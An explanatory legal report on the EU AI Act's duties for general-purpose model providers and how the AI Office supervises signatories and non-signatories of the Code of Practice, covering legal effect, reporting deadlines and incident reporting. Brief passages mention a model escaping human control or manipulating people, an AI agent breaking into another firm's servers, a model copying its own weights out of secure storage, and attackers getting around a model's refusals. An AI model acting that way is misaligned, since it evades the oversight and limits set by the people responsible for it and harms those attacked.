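# How the EU AI Office Supervises Signatories and Non-Signatories of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

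## The AI Act's duties, the Code of Practice and who has signed it

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of its rules concern AI systems, meaning products such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications. One chapter concerns the models behind those products, which companies such as OpenAI, Google and Mistral AI train once and then use in many products. Companies that supply such models in the EU must document them and have a copyright policy, and those with the most powerful models must also control the risk of large-scale harm.

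The Act sets out these duties in a page or so. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, is a much longer, voluntary document on how a company can meet them. Most of the leading developers have signed it. Meta has not, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has signed only one of its three chapters. All these companies have the same legal duties, but signing affects how a company shows that it meets them and how closely the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model providers, says it will check.

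### The models and companies that the Act covers

The AI Act's definition, reprinted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, describes a general-purpose AI model as one with "significant generality" that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that companies can build into a variety of other systems. The definition covers models regardless of how they are released, including those that anyone can download and those offered as paid online services. It excludes models in research or prototyping before release.

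The provider is whoever develops such a model, or has somebody else develop it, and places it on the EU market, "whether for payment or free of charge". The law firm Taylor Wessing points to recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, which treats a developer that releases a product containing its own model as having placed the model on the market too. So a company cannot avoid the duties by keeping its model in-house and offering the public only a chatbot. Taylor Wessing also thought that a company that fine-tunes an existing model into a new one likely becomes the new model's provider.

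A smaller group of models carries systemic risk, and their providers have extra duties. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models that has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. In practice, the first test is how much computing power was used in training. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), according to the European Commission's questions and answers on the Code. Compute is a crude measure of a model's abilities, but a company can estimate it before the model has finished training and can be tested.

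### The duties in Articles 53 and 55

Every provider has the four duties of Article 53. In the European Commission's *Article 53*, a page with the Act's text as it stood on 27 July 2026, they come to this:

1. Write technical documentation of the model, covering its training, testing and evaluation results, keep it current, and hand it to the AI Office or national authorities on request.
2. Give companies that want to build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do, and to meet their own duties under the Act.
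3. Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for detecting and respecting the notices by which rightsholders opt out of text and data mining.
4. Publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content that went into training, on a template from the AI Office.

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties if they publish the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and information on its architecture and use. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, even if they are free and open-source.

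Article 55 adds four more duties for systemic-risk models. The first is to evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. The European Commission's *Recital 114* particularly emphasizes testing before the first release and allows either in-house or independent testers. The second duty is to assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they stem from the model's development, release or use. When the AI Office began enforcement, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gave examples of these risks. A model might escape human control, manipulate people, threaten their fundamental rights, or contribute to a cyberattack or an incident involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear hazards. The third duty is to track serious incidents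 and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". The fourth is to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

Both articles allow a provider to show compliance in more than one way. A provider may rely on a code of practice until there is a harmonised standard, which is a European technical standard that the Commission has requested. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must show "alternative adequate means" of compliance, which the Commission assesses.

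### The AI Office and the three dates

The Act defines the AI Office as a function of the Commission, not an independent agency, and its powers are legally the Commission's own. The Office had 145 people in six teams at the end of July 2026, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Commission has asked for 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. A panel of 60 independent scientific experts advises the Office.

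The AI Office has a small staff for supervising general-purpose models. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for this work alone, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The two teams closest to the work had a combined 72 people in July 2026, some of whom may not supervise model providers. A regulator this small would clearly benefit from receiving companies' evidence in a common format, which the Code provides.

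Since 2 August 2025, providers have had to comply with the duties for any model they place on the market. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce those duties. It can demand documents and impose fines, among other powers. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models placed on the market before 2 August 2025. The AI Omnibus, a 2026 amendment that postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, did not change the start of enforcement for model providers, according to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor. One company can therefore have a recent model that is subject to enforcement now and an older one that is still in its transition period.

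### Who wrote the Code and what is in it

The AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts to lead the drafting, which began in July 2024. They held three rounds of consultation, with more than 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops. Over 1,400 people took part, from industry, universities, civil society, rightsholders and national governments. The contributors included model providers, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), so some of the companies that now have to decide whether to sign the Code helped shape its text.

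The Code has twelve commitments, each broken down into more specific measures. Of its three chapters, Transparency and Copyright have one commitment each, and Safety and Security has the other ten. The first two chapters are for all providers. The third is for providers of models with systemic risk, although others may sign it.

The Transparency chapter covers the first two duties of Article 53. Signatories fill in a standard Model Documentation Form, covering details such as the model's architecture, its training data and the energy used in training. They keep the form for ten years after the model's release. Companies building on the model should normally get the information they need within 14 days of asking, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

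The Copyright chapter covers the third duty. Its measures are mostly about web crawlers, the programs that collect training text from the internet. A signatory's crawlers must not get around paywalls, must skip sites that European authorities have identified as persistent infringers, and must obey robots.txt, the file that sets out what crawlers may take from a website. Signatories also try to keep their models from producing infringing output, and they name a contact to whom rightsholders can complain. Following these measures does not guarantee that a company has complied with copyright law, which is for the courts to decide.

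No chapter of the Code covers the fourth duty, the public summary of training content. The AI Office has a separate template for that summary, which is the same for every provider, whether or not it has signed the Code.

The commitments in the Safety and Security chapter roughly follow the life of a model. The company first writes a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it will assess and limit systemic risks, and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of finalising it. It then identifies the risks its model could pose and analyses them by testing the model and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be. Next it decides whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria fixed in advance. These criteria must include measurable risk tiers, at least one of which its models have not yet reached. The company also has to leave a safety margin, since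 testing can miss capabilities and safeguards can fail. If a risk is unacceptable, the company has to add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it, and then assess the risk again.

Each company writes these criteria itself, though it has to justify them. The Code therefore fixes the procedure more firmly than the level of safety, and two signatories can both follow it while accepting different levels of risk.

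In the remaining five commitments, signatories agree to adopt safety mitigations, such as filtering data or training the model to refuse certain requests, and to secure the model against theft or misuse. They also agree to send the AI Office a Model Report before release, describing the risks they found and what they did about them. The last two commitments are to report serious incidents and to keep records. Signatories must keep safety documentation for at least ten years.

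Commitment 8, which comes between the Model Report and incident reporting, covers who inside the company is responsible for systemic risk. It divides the work into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. In October 2026, more than a year after the Code came out, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) gave companies a legal analysis and a detailed checklist for this one commitment. The meaning of some parts of the Code was still being worked out when companies signed it in 2025.

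As the Commission maintains, the Code creates no legal obligations beyond those in the Act, but it is much more specific. For example, Article 55 requires only that serious incidents be reported "without undue delay", while the Code sets deadlines by severity, the shortest being two days for an incident that disrupts critical infrastructure. A company outside the Code has no fixed deadline and has to persuade the AI Office that its own interpretation of "undue delay" is adequate.

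The Code gained official standing on 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began to apply. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, each confirmed the Code as an adequate tool for showing compliance, as MLex reported in *AI Act's code of practice as official compliance tool confirmed* (2025). Providers can therefore rely on the Code to prove that they meet their duties.

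### Who has signed

To sign the Code, someone with authority to bind the company, such as a senior executive, fills in a form and emails it to the AI Office. According to the European Commission's questions and answers on signing, there is no deadline, and a signatory can withdraw at any time. It can also opt out of whole chapters, though it then loses the Code's benefits for the duties those chapters cover. Companies that do not yet have a model can also sign, as "potential future" providers.

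The Commission asked companies with models already on the market to sign before 1 August 2025, which meant signing before the official endorsement. Some signed with visible reluctance. On 30 July, Google announced in a blog post that it would sign, but its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned in the same post that the Act and the Code could slow down AI in Europe (Kroet, 2025, *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*).

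The first list, on the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), had 26 full signatories. The Commission has updated that page since, and the number has gone up and then down:

| Date of the list | Full signatories | Changes since the previous list |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 26 | First list |
| 17 April 2026 | 28 | Black Forest Labs and LINAGORA added; re-inventa listed in place of Re-AuditIA |
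| 1 August 2026 | 21 | Eight names gone; AI Studio Delta added |
| 9 September 2026 | 21 | None |

On all four dates xAI appeared separately, as a signatory of the Safety and Security chapter only.

On 9 September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 full signatories. They included six large American companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM) and two prominent European developers, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. The other thirteen were Cohere, ServiceNow, WRITER, Black Forest Labs, LINAGORA, Pleias, Almawave, Domyn, Fastweb, Bria AI, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. Eighteen of the 21 had been on the list from the start.

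The eight names that disappeared all belonged to small companies: Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing. They were still on the European Commission's page in April 2026 but not on 1 August, the day before enforcement began. The Commission gave no reason on the page. The companies may have withdrawn, or the Commission may have removed signatories that had no model to supervise. Some may still be signatories, because the Commission publishes only the names of those that agree to appear.

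The drop from 28 to 21 signatories is less serious than it looks. No large developer left, and according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, most of the relevant providers of the most advanced models have signed the Code and are implementing it. The "more than 180" signatories in the Commission's July 2026 announcement are not comparable, because they signed a different code, on labelling AI-generated content.

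No large developer has joined since August 2025. Before the first list of signatories came out, Meta announced that it would not sign, and Soares noted that it was still outside the Code at the end of July 2026. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists the Chinese companies Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek as non-signatories, and none of them was on the September list. These companies and Meta must show compliance by other means for any model they place on the EU market, and xAI must do the same for transparency and copyright.

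## What following the Code counts for in law

Accounts of the Code differ on what a company gains in law by following it. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, EU regulators "will assume" that the company meets the corresponding requirements of the AI Act. But *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published*, a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, says the Code "does not provide legal certainty". The European Commission promises signatories "more legal certainty" than if they proved compliance in another way. The encyclopedia article overstates the benefit. The other two claims are compatible, because a company can have more certainty and still be far from a guarantee.

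### The three routes to compliance

Two almost identical paragraphs of the Act, Articles 53(4) and 55(2), offer three routes to compliance, and each route gives a provider something different in law:

| Route | What the provider has to show | What it gets in law | Open in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Code | That it carries out the Code's commitments | A recognised way to demonstrate compliance, which the Commission can still dispute | Yes |
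| A harmonised standard | That it meets the standard | A presumption of conformity with the duties that the standard covers | No, because there is no such standard yet |
| Alternative adequate means | That its own measures fulfil each duty | Whatever the Commission concludes after assessing them | Yes |

A company can take different routes for different duties, as xAI must.

Paragraph 100 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) states that compliance with a harmonised standard grants a presumption of conformity, but adherence to a code of practice does not. The presumption means that the Commission has to accept that a provider complies with the duties the standard covers, unless the Commission can show otherwise. A provider that follows the Code puts forward its documentation and risk assessments, and the Commission decides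 whether they are good enough.

The difference makes sense given how the two kinds of text are produced. For a harmonised standard, the Commission issues a formal request, the European standards bodies write the text, and the Commission checks it before citing it in the Official Journal. A member state or the European Parliament can formally object. In *James Elliott Construction* (C-613/14, 2016), the Court of Justice held that such a standard forms part of EU law. The Code, by contrast, went from a call for participants to official endorsement in about a year, and the Parliament had no formal right to object to it.

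Another reason for caution is that, under the Code, signatories write their own criteria for how much systemic risk is acceptable. A presumption of conformity would come close to presuming that whatever level of risk a company chose was lawful.

The Code is a stopgap until there is a harmonised standard. That could take a long time, since the Commission had not requested a standard for general-purpose models in the months after the Code came out. The AI Omnibus of July 2026 gave the Commission a new duty to request standards, but only for high-risk AI systems. If the Commission requests a standard for models and the result is late or unsatisfactory, it can write "common specifications" itself through an implementing act, a binding measure adopted under the control of a committee of member states. Under Article 41 of the Act, common specifications carry the same presumption of conformity as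 a harmonised standard.

Paragraph 104 of the European Commission's Guidelines also allows the AI Office to consider whether a provider has implemented relevant technical standards, for example on cybersecurity. Like following the Code, implementing these standards is evidence in the provider's favour but creates no presumption.

### What a provider that follows the Code can rely on

Following the Code does not guarantee that regulators will treat a company as compliant. The Code's opening objectives state that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance", as reprinted in the *Code of Practice Explorer*, a website run by the Future of Life Institute, an AI-safety nonprofit. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025), a law firm note, concludes that a company can follow the Code and still be fined.

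Still, the right to "rely on" a code must have some legal effect. The most sensible reading is that the Commission has accepted the Code as a way to demonstrate compliance and can dispute only how a provider has applied it. For example, if a signatory uses the Model Documentation Form for its technical documentation, the Commission can hardly object that the form covers the wrong information, but it can object that the answers are false, vague or out of date. A company that uses its own format has to defend both the format and its answers.

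The legal protection a provider gets from following the Code varies across its three chapters. For documentation, the Code lists what a provider has to write down, so a provider that completes the form honestly faces little legal risk. For systemic risk, the Code mostly sets out a procedure, and a careful company can follow every step and still reach a conclusion that the Commission rejects. The Code therefore gives the least protection for the duties where the potential harm is greatest, which is arguably how it should be.

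### Signing, adhering and leaving

These benefits come from carrying out the Code, and a signature is only a promise to do so. In paragraph 94 of the Guidelines, the European Commission wrote that providers can demonstrate compliance "by adhering to" an adequate code. It attached a weaker benefit to signing, reasoning that signatories will enjoy "increased trust" because they will be transparent about their measures. According to paragraph 98, the commitments had no bearing on compliance before 2 August 2025 because there were no duties to comply with until then.

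Article 56(7) uses the word "adhere" more loosely. In the current text, reprinted in Holistic AI's *Article 56*, the AI Office may invite all providers "to adhere to the codes of practice", which can only mean joining them. A lawyer could use this to argue that a signature is enough for the purposes of Article 53(4). The argument is weak, because Article 53(4) is about demonstrating compliance, which a provider can't do by signing a code it doesn't follow.

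A company that signs the Code but neglects half of it has no evidence from the Code that it complies with the Act on that half. A company that never signs but copies every measure formally relies on alternative adequate means, and has to explain to the AI Office how it complies. But a gap analysis, which compares a company's own measures with the Code's, would find no gap, and the company's evidence of compliance would be as good as a diligent signatory's.

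The Code is not a contract with the Commission, and Latham & Watkins note that it is not legally binding. A signatory that breaks a commitment does not automatically break the law. For example, if it misses one of the Code's deadlines for reporting a serious incident, the legal question is still whether it reported "without undue delay" under Article 55. The signatory would find it hard to argue that it had, because it had agreed to report sooner.

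Under paragraph 94, a signatory that opts out of a chapter loses the ability to rely on the Code only "in that respect" and can still rely on the chapters it signed. The Commission does not let signatories opt out of single measures. A company that objects to one rule about web crawlers can either sign the Copyright chapter and fall short on that rule, or opt out and lose the ability to rely on the chapter for its entire copyright policy.

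The Act expressly provides for only one kind of partial adherence. Under Article 56(7), providers whose models carry no systemic risk can limit themselves to the duties of Article 53, which in practice means the Code's Transparency and Copyright chapters. xAI did the reverse by signing only the Safety and Security chapter. The Commission accepted this, and no one seems likely to challenge it in court.

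Paragraph 97 of the Guidelines allows a provider without a systemic-risk model to sign the Safety and Security chapter. In its questions and answers on signing, the European Commission expects such a provider to name the models to which it will apply the chapter. The provider gains little in law by signing, since it has no Article 55 duties with which to prove compliance. A company that plans to train a much larger model might still want practice in applying the chapter.

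A signatory that withdraws keeps all its duties under the Act but must then show by other means that it fulfils them. A signature covers only the text that the company signed, so the Commission cannot tighten the Code and hold existing signatories to the new commitments. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and invite signatories to sign any new version. A company that declined to sign an update would be in an uncertain position, because the Commission could decide that the old version was no longer adequate.

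### Duties that the Code leaves uncovered

A provider that adheres fully to the Code must still fulfil some legal duties separately. The most important is to publish a summary of its training content under Article 53(1)(d), a duty the Code does not cover.

The Code's omission of the training-content summary is odd, because Article 56(2) lists the summary's level of detail among the subjects codes should aim to cover. The AI Office covered it in a separate template instead. A company that signed all three chapters but never published a summary would breach the Act, however well it followed the Code.

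In endorsing the Code, the Commission found that it "adequately covers" the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, according to *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*, an article by CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy. For the training summary, that is true only if one counts the template together with the Code.

In paragraph 94, the European Commission limits the Code's role to the duties in Articles 53(1) and 55(1). Even if it signs the Code, a company still has to notify the Commission within two weeks when its model meets the threshold for systemic risk (Article 52), and a company based outside the EU generally still has to appoint a representative inside it (Article 54).

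Copyright law is separate too, so a publisher can still sue a signatory for copying its books. Latham & Watkins suggested that the documentation a company keeps under the Code may help it defend against civil claims. A company that kept the same records without signing could get the same benefit.

### An adequate code and an approved code

The Code has been assessed as "adequate" but never "approved". Until July 2026, these were two separate steps. The original Article 56(6), in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act, required the AI Office and the AI Board to assess whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55. The Commission could then approve the code by implementing act, giving it "a general validity within the Union".

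On 1 August 2025 the Commission and the Board completed the adequacy assessment, but the Commission never took the further step of formally approving the Code, which would have given it general validity. Some law firms mixed the two up. Baker McKenzie (2025) reported that the Commission had confirmed the Code's "formal approval", and Latham & Watkins wrote that the endorsement gave the Code "general validity" and called the endorsements "adequacy decisions". CADE describes the Commission's endorsement as an opinion, which, unlike a decision, is not binding under the EU treaties.

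In its adequacy assessment, the Commission compared the Code's commitments with the Act's requirements and concluded that the Code covered them. It did not examine whether any particular company complied. Under Article 56(4), codes should contain key performance indicators "as appropriate". This Code has no formal ones, but its reporting commitments were accepted by the Commission as adequate for the time being, CADE reports. The Commission can reassess the Code later.

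Nobody established what "general validity" would have meant. The text better supports the weaker of two readings, that approval would have given the Code a firmer and more formal status across the EU without making it compulsory. On the stronger reading, an approved Code would have been the only measure of compliance for every provider, signatory or not, with no alternative means allowed. But Article 53(4) requires alternative means from providers that do not adhere to an "approved" code, so the drafters evidently expected some companies to stay outside even an approved one.

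The question has since lost its practical importance because the European Union replaced Article 56(6) in the Omnibus and removed the power to approve a code. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives 27 July 2026 as the date the whole amendment took effect, six days before the Commission's enforcement powers began. Paragraph 99 of the Guidelines, which describes approval and general validity, is therefore out of date. The Commission now assesses adequacy by itself instead of jointly with the Board, but it must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion.

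Under the same amendment, the Commission must assess whether *adherence* to codes on labelling AI-generated content is adequate to ensure compliance, but only whether codes on general-purpose models *cover* the duties. The test for the labelling code is therefore stricter, at least on paper, although Reed Smith, a law firm, describes that code as "formally adequate" and the Commission also calls the Code on general-purpose models adequate. If lawmakers had wanted the Commission to certify that following the Code on general-purpose models leads to compliance, they could have used the wording they chose for labelling codes.

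The Omnibus amends nothing between Articles 50 and 56, so Article 53(4) still refers to providers that do not adhere to an "approved code of practice". Read literally, this covers every provider in the EU, since the Commission never approved a code and no longer has the power to do so. OpenAI and Mistral AI would then have to show alternative adequate means of compliance, just as Meta does, and the Code would not provide a separate route.

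A court would be unlikely to accept that reading. The first sentence of Article 53(4) lets providers rely on codes "within the meaning of Article 56" and does not mention approval. Under the literal reading, the third sentence would cancel what the first one grants, and courts generally avoid interpretations that leave a provision with no effect. "Approved" also makes sense as a loose term for a code that has passed the adequacy assessment. The European Commission reads it that way in paragraph 94 and has told companies so. The word therefore probably does not matter, but a cautious signatory could protect itself with little effort by explaining in its documents how each measure meets the Act's duty as well as the Code's commitment.

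The Commission has one way to impose detailed rules on signatories and non-signatories alike. Under Article 56(9), it can adopt binding "common rules" if the AI Office finds a code inadequate. The sentence granting this power opens with the date 2 August 2025, so lawyers could argue about whether it still applies to a code that was adequate then but later becomes inadequate. If it does, the Commission can replace an inadequate code with compulsory rules, but it cannot make an adequate code compulsory.

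### How far the Guidelines bind the Commission

Much of what signatories expect from the AI Office rests on the Guidelines, which are soft law. They have practical and indirect legal effects but are not binding. In paragraph 9, the European Commission states that the Guidelines do not bind providers and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. It also states that it will base its enforcement on the Guidelines. A signatory will want to know whether it can hold the Commission to that statement.

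An authority's published guidelines can bind it up to a point. The leading case is *Dansk Rørindustri* (C-189/02 P), a 2005 judgment about a cartel of heating-pipe manufacturers. The Commission had calculated their fines using its own published guidelines. The Court of Justice held that such guidelines are not rules of law that an authority must always follow, but that an authority limits its own discretion by publishing them and announcing that it will apply them. It cannot then depart from them in an individual case without giving reasons compatible with equal treatment. If it does, a court may find that it has violated that principle or the company's legitimate expectations.

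The pipe makers' main complaint was that the Commission had applied fining guidelines introduced after the cartel's infringements, so they could not have expected the higher fines. The Court rejected this, answering that companies must reckon with changes in enforcement policy. This matters to signatories of the Code because under paragraph 116 the Commission can amend or withdraw the Guidelines at any review.

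The strength of the promise also depends on its wording, because EU courts protect legitimate expectations only when an authority has given precise and unconditional assurances. In paragraph 94, the Commission undertakes to "focus" its enforcement on monitoring signatories' adherence to the Code. That wording leaves room for other inquiries, so a signatory investigated on other grounds would struggle to show that the Commission had broken its promise. Paragraph 96 provides only that the Commission "may" treat implemented commitments as a mitigating factor when it sets fines. The firmest assurance in this part of the Guidelines is in paragraph 111 and does not depend on signing. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 do not have to retrain them or make them unlearn material where, for example, the work would be disproportionate.

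Unequal treatment would probably give a signatory a better case. If two companies had implemented the same measures for similar models and the Commission accepted one company's evidence but rejected the other's, it would have to explain why. Even then, the Guidelines could not excuse a breach of the Act, because no company can have a legitimate expectation that an authority will ignore the law.

The Guidelines can also influence national courts. In *Grimaldi* (C-322/88), decided in 1989, a migrant worker in Belgium sought compensation for a hand condition and relied on Commission recommendations about occupational diseases. The Court of Justice held that the recommendations gave him no enforceable rights, but that national courts had to consider them, especially where they helped to interpret other rules. A national court deciding what the AI Act requires of a model provider would probably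 have to treat the Guidelines the same way. However, paragraph 7 limits the Guidelines to the AI Act and excludes other EU laws, including those on liability.

A company will find it hard to challenge the Guidelines directly in court. In *Belgium v Commission* (C-16/16 P, 2018), Belgium asked the EU courts to annul a Commission recommendation on online gambling. The Court of Justice refused to hear the challenge because the recommendation was not intended to have binding effects. Michal Bobek, the Court's adviser in the case, had argued for a test that would allow more challenges, because soft law can change behaviour without binding anyone. The judges did not adopt his test, but they left an exception for a measure that is called a recommendation but is binding in substance.

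A non-signatory could try to use that exception because, under paragraph 95 of the Guidelines, providers outside the Code "will have to report" their measures to the AI Office, which sounds like an obligation. The Commission would answer, probably correctly, that the obligation comes from Article 53(4), since it cannot assess measures that nobody has reported to it. In any case, the period of about two months for bringing an action for annulment of the 2025 Guidelines ended long ago.

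Indirect challenges are more realistic. If the Commission fines a company or orders it to change a model, the company can contest that decision in the EU courts and argue that the Commission's reading of the Act is wrong. The judges would then interpret the Act for themselves. A dispute in a national court can also lead to a review. In *Fédération bancaire française* (C-911/19), a 2021 case about European Banking Authority guidelines, the Court of Justice held that the banks' federation could not have sought annulment of the guidelines but that a national court could ask it whether the guidelines were valid. This route is narrower for model providers, because the Commission alone enforces their duties and few disputes will start in national courts.

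The Code cannot be challenged in court either, for similar reasons. Independent experts wrote it, and the Commission endorsed it in a non-binding opinion. Lawmakers removed the power to approve the Code through an implementing act, which would have been binding and which an opponent could at least have tried to challenge in court.

### When a provider follows every measure and a risk remains

Suppose a signatory develops a model that is good at finding flaws in software. The company follows the Safety and Security chapter step by step. It identifies cyberattacks as a systemic risk, tests the model, trains it to refuse dangerous requests, leaves a safety margin and concludes that the remaining risk is acceptable by its own criteria. It sends the AI Office its Model Report and releases the model. Months later, the Commission evaluates the model and finds that moderately skilled attackers can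 get around the refusals and use it against hospital networks. The Commission considers the risk unmitigated, and the company replies that it has done everything in the Code.

The Commission would probably answer first that the company has not done everything the Code requires. Under Commitment 5, signatories implement "appropriate" mitigations to ensure that systemic risks are acceptable. If attackers can easily defeat the safeguards, the Commission can argue that they were not appropriate and that the company did not adhere to the Code. Much would then depend on whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the weakness. Latham & Watkins expected investigations of signatories to concentrate on whether a company's measures meet the Code's requirements.

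Even if the company wins that argument, perhaps because the attackers used a technique that nobody knew when the company tested the model, the Commission can still rely on Article 55 of the Act. That article requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence that they have. The company might object that the Commission found the Code adequate, but that finding concerned the Code's text, and following a text that covers the right subjects does not always lead to a safe result. Still, the Commission would be in the awkward position of having endorsed a method and then telling a company that it was not enough. The Commission would need to give specific reasons, and a court would expect it to address the company's evidence.

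Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to implement mitigation measures if its evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. It can also restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the market. It may not need to prove a breach to use these powers, which exist to reduce danger, and a provider's good record does not make its model less dangerous. The record would count for much more if the Commission wanted to impose a fine, because it would first have to show that the provider had broken its duties intentionally or negligently.

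The company would be in a much stronger position if it had followed a harmonised standard that covered this risk, because the Commission would have to presume that it complied with Article 55 and produce its own evidence to rebut that presumption. The Commission could still ask for new safeguards under Article 93. A company outside the Code that had taken the same precautions would have had to persuade the Commission that its whole method was sound before the two discussed the hospital networks.

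## How the AI Office supervises signatories

The AI Office supervises signatories mostly through the documents they send it. The Commission promised to focus its enforcement on "monitoring their adherence" to the Code, but the Guidelines set no procedure for doing so. The Code's reporting schedule fills much of that gap. The AI Office can use the documents to check whether a company reported on time and in full, and whether it followed its own Safety and Security Framework.

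Almost all of this reporting concerns models with systemic risk. A signatory with a less powerful model keeps its documentation on file and sends it only when the AI Office asks, so it could go years without sending anything.

### From training to release

Suppose a signatory is training its first model with systemic risk and plans to release it on 1 June 2027. On 1 February it realises that the training will take more than 10^25 operations. Its first deadline is 15 February, because the Act gives it two weeks to notify the Commission.

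The other deadlines come from the Code, as published by the European Commission. If the company notifies on the last day, it has four more weeks, until 15 March, to approve its Framework internally. It must also approve the Framework at least two weeks before release, but this matters only if it notifies late. The AI Office then gets the unredacted Framework within five business days, by 22 March. An established developer would already have a Framework and would only need to update it.

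The Framework contains the company's criteria for acceptable risk and its forecast of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached so far. The forecast can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. It may be the most useful part for a regulator, because it gives the AI Office some warning of a dangerous capability before any model has it.

During training, the company runs quick tests at "trigger points" it chooses, for example each time it has used a certain amount of compute. It does not have to send the AI Office the results as they come in. If a test shows that the model is unexpectedly good at designing pathogens, the AI Office may not hear about it until release, unless the company volunteers the information.

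Before release, the company carries out a full risk assessment and writes its Model Report. The report explains why the company considers the risks acceptable and what could change that conclusion. It includes the results of all relevant evaluations, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each, so that AI Office staff can see what the model did as well as how it scored. The company also describes how it plans to develop the model over the next six months.

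The company must give the AI Office access to the Model Report by the time it puts the model on the market. It does not need the AI Office's approval, so it can send the report and release the model on the same day. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days late, which is 22 June in this example. The company must then provide an interim report without delay, with its reasons for going ahead and any developments that change the wider risk landscape. The AI Office could therefore receive the detailed test results three weeks after the release.

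### After release

If the model is among the company's most capable, the company sends the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months, so the first update is due by 1 December 2027. The company can skip an update if the model has not changed since the last report, if a more capable model is less than a month from release, or if the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process.

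Some events require an earlier update. The company must revise the report if it has reason to believe that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds, for example because outside researchers have found a capability that its tests missed. The Code allows "a reasonable amount of time" for this. But if the company deliberately makes a change, such as giving the model new tools that materially change its abilities, it must finish a new risk assessment and update the report before the change goes live. The AI Office may not receive the update until five business days after the company approves it.

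The company must also review its Framework by 1 June 2028, a year after release. The review covers any failures to follow the Framework and the reasons for them. The company must send the AI Office any updated Framework with a log of the changes, but the Code does not expressly require it to send the review. This omission is strange in a system based on monitoring adherence, although the AI Office can presumably ask for the review.

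The company keeps other material ready for such requests, including detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards, a record of key risk management decisions, and the Model Documentation Form. When the AI Office asks for items from the form, it must state its legal basis and purpose, and it can ask only for what it strictly needs. The Code sets no standard deadline, so the company has as long as the request allows.

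### Serious incidents

The shortest deadlines apply when something goes wrong. The European Commission published four time limits for a first report, all in calendar days:

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
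| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

Companies have longer to report a death than a cyberattack, presumably because an attack can keep spreading while the company investigates. The deadlines apply whether the model caused the harm directly or indirectly, and even if the company only reasonably suspects that the model was involved.

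The time limit for reporting an incident starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, which may be long after the incident. A company that did not look for incidents would therefore rarely have any to report. To prevent this, signatories agree to look for incidents in sources such as police reports, news coverage, social media and research papers, and to make it easy for users and other companies to report them.

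Suppose that on 6 September 2027 the company discovers that an AI agent running on its model has broken into another firm's servers. By 11 September, it must send the AI Office a first report covering what happened, who was harmed, how the model was involved and what the company is doing about it. An analysis of the root cause can come later. The company then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. An incident counts as resolved once the company has taken corrective measures, so the company largely controls when the 60 days begin.

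Near misses, in which a serious incident could have happened but did not, have no separate reporting deadline. If the company had stopped the agent before it did any damage, the AI Office might have learned of the episode only from a later update to the Model Report. This gap in the AI Office's knowledge matters because near misses are often the best warning of a serious accident.

Under the Code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Without this rule, companies would have a strong reason to decide that an incident was not serious. The Act's own reporting duty also binds companies outside the Code. In paragraph 103 of the Guidelines, the European Commission (2025) interpreted that duty to cover serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model, including cases where a model copies its own weights out of secure storage.

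### A "collaborative, staged, and proportionate" approach

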